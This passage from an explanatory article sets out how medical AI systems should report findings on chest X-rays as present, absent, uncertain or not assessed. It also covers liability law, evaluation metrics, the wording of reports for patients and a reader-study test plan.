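The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, takes effect sooner. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software as a product, which removes the first obstacle that US patients face. The patient must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, so *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* goes too far when it describes the directive as ending the need to prove a specific algorithmic defect. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if technical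 complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

The directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person, so a licence like HeartWise's would not block a claim under it. According to its recitals, which guide how courts interpret it, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer could still argue that a well-placed flag shows its product was not defective, but it could not rely on flags alone to excuse a system that leaves open a question the public is entitled to expect it to answer.

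### What radiology bodies advise

Professional guidance matters in court because experts use it to explain what competent doctors do. The American and Canadian radiology standards already expect a radiologist who cannot answer a question to explain why. Because these standards govern the radiologist's own report, a radiologist who omits the AI's open finding from that report would struggle to argue that the software had met this duty. The American College of Radiology has also stated, in a passage that Bernstein and colleagues quote, that AI is never "in place of" radiologists, who will have a key role in supervising it.

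Radiologists disagree about legal responsibility for harm from an AI system. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* describes, 41% expected the radiologist to be responsible, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

*Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) calls on academic societies to write guidelines on when a doctor may justifiably overrule an AI. It also raises the possibility that failing to use a highly accurate AI could one day breach the duty of care. Open findings need their own guidelines on who must review a flag, how quickly, and what counts as a review. A court could then compare what the ward did about the shadow behind the heart with what the profession expects, instead of hearing a different answer from each side's expert.

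## How should a partial report be written and tested?

A partial report should label every finding on the system's list as present, absent, uncertain or not assessed. When it flags a finding as uncertain or not assessed, it should also give a reason and a next step. Most automatic tests of AI reports can't show whether a system does this well, because they score a flagged finding the same as one the report doesn't mention, or count the flag as an error. The most important test is whether readers miss more disease on flagged findings than they would without AI.

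### Four states of a finding

The report on the breathless patient should mark the right pleural effusion as "present". It should mark a left pleural effusion as "absent" if the image shows the lower corner of the left lung and that corner is clear. It should mark pneumonia behind the heart as "uncertain", because the system examined the shadow there but could not tell whether it was pneumonia. It should mark pneumothorax as "not assessed", because the image leaves out the tips of the lungs.

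A finding that a report does not mention could be in any of the four states, and readers disagree about which to assume. In the survey *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, 63% of clinicians and 43% of radiologists agreed that leaving out an organ implies that the radiologist has not looked at it closely. The survey was small, so the difference between the groups means little, but opinion was divided within each. Guidelines don't settle the question either, since only three of the six reviewed in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* recommend reporting normal findings.

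A finding that a report doesn't mention may still be present. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists look again at chest X-rays from a public collection. At least one of the two saw a definite or probable effusion in 16 of the 81 X-rays (20%) whose original reports did not mention one. The figures were 10% for collapsed lung tissue and 7% for an enlarged heart. Requiring both radiologists to agree would have given lower figures.

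Kobayashi and colleagues' training method treats an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent, so that the model doesn't learn to copy these omissions. This choice also affects test scores. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on CT reports after labelling each finding as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. On abdominal scans, the model's AUROC was 0.923 when they skipped unmentioned findings and 0.889 when they counted them as absent.

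### When "unsure" becomes "absent"

*MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) describes a research prototype released in August. A classifier gives each of 14 chest findings a probability, a second program locates the positive ones, and a language model writes the report from those results without seeing the image. A reader can therefore check the findings in the report against the list of probabilities.

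Any finding with a probability below 0.5 goes into the report as a "pertinent negative", the usual term for a relevant finding that is absent. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy argue that this "keeps the uncertainty visible instead of rounding it away". It does stop the system from silently dropping findings, but probabilities of 0.45 and 0.01 both become negatives. Unless the report also prints the probability, a ward doctor who reads "no pneumothorax" can't tell whether the classifier was nearly undecided.

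Their own results show that this rule could hide a lot of disease. On 12,000 test X-rays, the classifier never reported 11 of its 14 findings as present. It reported a pneumothorax on about seven of the roughly 590 X-rays labelled as showing one. The rule would count the other 580 or so as negative, along with all of the roughly 320 enlarged hearts.

The classifier had only brief training on very small images, and Nagarajan and Venkatapathy say it is not usable as a detector. A better classifier would miss less, but the rule would still report uncertain findings as absent. They propose a separate threshold for each finding, which should help the classifier detect more disease, but one threshold per finding can only separate "present" from "absent". To add "uncertain", the system needs two thresholds, such as the limits of 0.02 and 0.80 in the earlier cost rule, and must flag any score between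 them. "Not assessed" depends on a separate check that the image shows the relevant anatomy.

A language model can also fill out a report with fluent text that seems to answer a question the system left open. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy show a sample report from another version of MIRROR, in which the language model does receive the image. The report describes the lower corners of the lungs as clear, which suggests that there is no sizeable effusion, but no part of the system had assessed those corners. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed sentence for each state instead of letting a model compose the report.

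### How automatic tests score silence

Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues showed in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (October 2026) that how unmentioned findings are handled can change how much a model seems to improve with training. Their model fills in a checklist of up to 12 findings from an X-ray, often leaving some out. A separate checking model then reads the checklist, without the image, and decides whether it supports a sentence such as "No pleural effusion".

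The researchers trained the first model by rewarding it for checklists that led the checking model to the right verdict. During training, they entered every unmentioned finding as absent. Afterwards, they gave two checking models the same saved checklists in two versions, one with unmentioned findings left blank and one with them entered as absent. The score is the share of correct sentences that a checking model accepts minus the share of incorrect sentences it accepts. A sentence counts as correct if it matches a label taken from the original report.

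| Checking model | Gain from training, gaps left blank | Gain from training, gaps entered as absent |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| An independent medical model | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |

Chance could explain each model's change taken separately, but probably not the difference of about six points between them. The absent entries account for most of that difference, and the rest may come from putting the findings in a fixed order. A developer who used only one checking model and one format could report a gain anywhere from three to seven points for the same training.

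The checking models varied widely in how they handled findings that a checklist did not mention. When the label recorded such a finding as absent, one model accepted a sentence denying it 1% of the time and another 97%. Marking the unmentioned findings as absent on the checklist made seven of the eight models accept nearly all of these sentences. But those seven also accepted at least 90% of the denials that were wrong, such as "No pleural effusion" for a patient whose label recorded an effusion.

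When the researchers penalised gaps in the checklist in a further round of training, the model filled in all 12 findings every time, but they detected no improvement in its ability to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. They recommend stating how a test treats unmentioned findings, and reporting results under more than one rule when the conclusion depends on which rule is used.

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, take a different approach in a metric that they published in November. A vision-language model estimates the probability *I* that each finding is present in the X-ray, and the metric compares the report with those estimates. Before weighting, each finding scores:

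- *I* − 0.75 if the report describes it as present
- 0.25 − *I* if the report describes it as absent
- 0 if the report does not mention it

These scores come from squared error. Saying "present" has an expected squared error of 1 − *I*, and saying "absent" has one of *I*. Saying nothing counts as a forecast of 50%, which always has a squared error of 0.25. A statement's score is 0.25 minus its squared error, so "present" gains points on average only if *I* is above 0.75, and "absent" only if *I* is below 0.25.

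The metric works better when it scores unmentioned findings as a separate state. With that state, it ranked radiologists' reports above those from MAIRA-2, a report-writing model, in 66.5% of comparisons. Without it, the figure fell to 48.6%.

But RadRef cannot record a flag, because the software can only label a finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned. Suppose *I* is 0.4 for the pneumonia behind the heart. "Possible pneumonia" scores −0.35, because the metric counts a hedge as "present". Leaving pneumonia out scores zero, and "uncertain, needs a radiologist" probably does too. A developer using RadRef to choose between two systems would therefore have no reason to prefer the one that flags its gaps. The metric also treats the two errors symmetrically. At a probability of 0.2, "no pneumothorax" gets a small positive score, although under the earlier penalties that answer would do ten times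 as much harm as a flag.

Other tools have similar limitations. *CLEAR* (2025) applies the label "unclear" whenever a report does not clearly indicate that a finding is present or absent, which covers silence, hedges and flags. *MOSAIC* (2025) has a separate code for unmentioned findings, but it classes "The cardiac size cannot be evaluated" as uncertainty, along with ambiguous phrases such as "The cardiac contours are stable". The reference answers for *Ran Score* (2026) exclude uncertain cases. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) presents a checker that marks an inconsistency whenever an image classifier assigns high confidence to a finding and the report hedges, denies or omits it. The checker could mark a justified flag as an error, although Cheng and colleagues note that treating hedges this way is a convention of their test, not a clinical rule.

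### A partial report for the breathless patient

A good partial report on the invented X-ray might begin with this summary:

> This X-ray cuts off the tips of both lungs, so it cannot show whether there is a pneumothorax. The patient needs an examination now and a repeat X-ray, aimed higher. There is a right pleural effusion. A shadow behind the heart needs a radiologist's review tonight. Any finding marked "not assessed" may still be present.

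The full list would follow:

| Finding | State | Evidence, or reason for the gap | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pleural effusion | Present | Fluid clearly visible beside the right lung | – |
| Left pleural effusion | Absent | Lower corner of the left lung in view and clear | – |
| Pneumothorax | Not assessed | Lung tips outside the picture | A repeat X-ray that includes them, or a CT scan |
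| Pneumonia behind the heart | Uncertain | Faint shadow, poor exposure, and the software is often wrong in this area | A radiologist's review, with the patient's temperature and blood results |
| Change since the last X-ray | Not assessed | No earlier X-ray supplied | Any earlier chest X-ray |

A fixed line at the end could name what the software never checks, such as rib fractures.

The same results with silent omissions would read:

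> Right pleural effusion. No left pleural effusion.

Both statements are true, so this report would score perfectly on a test that checks only the answers the system gave. But the report gives ward staff an explanation for the breathlessness without giving them any reason to look for another.

With a hedge on every line, the report would read:

> Probable right pleural effusion. Left pleural effusion unlikely. Pneumothorax cannot be excluded. Possible pneumonia behind the heart. Change since previous X-rays cannot be excluded. Clinical correlation recommended.

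This version mentions everything but describes an obvious effusion in almost the same terms as a faint shadow. Doctors also disagree about what "possible" means, and they can't tell from "cannot be excluded" that the lung tips are missing from the image or that another X-ray would help.

Hospital software can lose the reason for a gap in a report before the report reaches the ward. DICOM, the standard format for medical images and related results, has separate codes for "All algorithms succeeded; without findings" and "Not all algorithms succeeded; without findings" (*PS3.16 2026c*, 2026). These codes record whether the software ran, but not whether the image was adequate to answer the question. If a pneumothorax detector ran normally on this X-ray and found nothing, the first code would be correct but would look like an all-clear.

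IHE's *Radiology Technical Framework Supplement* (2022), a specification for exchanging AI results between hospital systems, treats failed and unattempted analyses as workflow information, not as clinical results. It notes that systems don't usually keep this information for long after the task ends. Developers should therefore list each failed or unattempted analysis in the report, along with the reason.

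### Evidence behind these choices

Experiments support only two features of the sample report. It marks a doubtful finding as open, which is better than giving a wrong answer, judging by the treatment decisions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. It also leaves out the model's best guess about the shadow, because people in Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment did best when they saw the flag without the guess.

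The layout is based on surveys. Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen (2024), in *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, questioned 146 clinicians in Johannesburg. About 78% wanted the report to address every organ system, normal or not, 74% preferred an itemised list, and 90% wanted radiologists to recommend further imaging where appropriate. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, 23 of 59 clinicians said they mainly read the conclusion of a report, so a flag that appears only in the full list could easily go unread. Because these surveys cover only doctors' preferences and reported habits, they don't show which layout leads to fewer missed diagnoses.

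The other choices are judgements that none of the experiments described so far has tested. Stating the reason for a gap and the next step seems sensible because clinicians may have taken the bare message in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment as an all-clear. The warning that "not assessed" does not mean "absent" addresses the same problem. Putting the pneumothorax before the effusion is meant to keep readers from ending their search at the obvious finding. Readers could stop noticing the warning if it appears on every report.

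If a report lists every absent finding, readers don't have to guess what an omission means, but a tool that covers 100 findings could bury two important flags under 90 negatives. The report could show the open and present findings first and let the reader expand the list of absent ones.

### When the patient is the only reader

Patients view 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, according to research cited in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). Some then ask an AI model to explain them. Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, gave a model the results of his own scan. He says the reply was that in general he looked fine, though he might want to ask a doctor a question or two.

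On a ward, a finding marked "needs a radiologist" can be sent to a particular person, but a patient at home has to arrange the follow-up. Under the earlier penalties, flagging the possible pneumonia adds a penalty of 1 if a radiologist then judges it correctly. If nobody follows up, the average penalty is 1 + 50 × 0.4 = 21, slightly more than the average of 20 for reporting it as absent. A flag for a patient therefore has to include an action the patient can take and a time limit.

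For the breathless patient, the urgent advice should come before any finding:

> You are short of breath, so get emergency care now and show the staff this message. Your X-ray shows fluid next to your right lung. It cannot show whether air has leaked around your lungs, because the top of the picture is missing. There is also a faint shadow that a doctor needs to check.

A patient usually can't check the system's answers. A doctor can see that the lung tips are missing from the image, and a radiologist may later catch a wrong "absent", but a reassured patient may never show the image to anyone. The system should therefore require a lower probability of disease to tell a patient that a dangerous finding is absent than to tell a doctor.

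If the patient uploads only the written report, the model has to treat any finding the report doesn't mention as unknown. For example, if the report doesn't mention pneumothorax, the model shouldn't tell the patient that the radiologist found none. It could suggest asking the doctor, "Did the X-ray show the tops of my lungs?"

### A test plan

Testers should fix the list of findings and an acceptable limit for each measure before they see any results. The correct answers should come from new readings by radiologists or from later tests, since the original reports leave out too much. Only a repeat X-ray or a CT scan can show whether there is a pneumothorax beyond the edge of the image.

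1. **Error on answered findings.** Testers count wrong "present" and wrong "absent" answers separately for each finding, because a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm.
2. **Coverage by finding and patient group.** A high average can hide a system that answers very little on bedside X-rays, where the patients are often sicker.
3. **Share of flags that were needed.** A flag is needed if the system's withheld answer was wrong, or if the image could not support any answer. The system has to record its withheld answers so that testers can check them.
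4. **Readers' misses on flagged findings.** Testers randomly assign readers to work without AI or with the partial report, then compare the two groups on the same findings. A miss means that the patient had the disease and the reader neither reported it nor ordered a test that would reveal it.

The readers should be the system's intended users, whether ward doctors or radiologists. A third group could receive the version with unflagged omissions, which would show whether the flags themselves help.

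To reliably detect a rise in misses from 30% to 40%, each group of readers in the comparison must make about 360 readings of flagged findings where the disease is present, for example 18 readers judging 20 such findings each. The number needed is somewhat higher in practice, because one reader's judgements tend to resemble each other.

This table gives invented results for a system that checks for ten findings on each of 200 X-rays, 40 of them taken at the bedside. The system flags 200 findings, of which 50 are actually present.

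| Measure | Result | Limit set in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on answered findings | 36 of 1,800 (2%) | At most 3% | Pass |
| Coverage, all X-rays | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | At least 85% | Pass |
| Coverage, bedside X-rays | 248 of 400 (62%) | At least 60% | Pass |
| Flags that were needed | 120 of 200 (60%) | At least 50% | Pass |
| Disease missed on flagged findings | 23 of 50 (46%) with the partial report, 15 of 50 (30%) unaided | At most 5 points above unaided | Fail |

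The 2% error rate looks excellent, but readers who use the system miss eight more diseases among the flagged findings than readers who work alone. The error rate excludes these misses because the system gave no answer on those findings. The developer could lower the rate further by flagging more doubtful findings, but that would shift mistakes from the software to its readers.

Failing the last measure doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor. The developer could keep the model, change how the report displays its flags, and repeat the reader test with new readers. If the system still left more disease undetected on flagged findings, the hospital would have to weigh that harm against the disease that the system's answers help readers find. After launch, staff should log how many flags someone resolved and how long each took.
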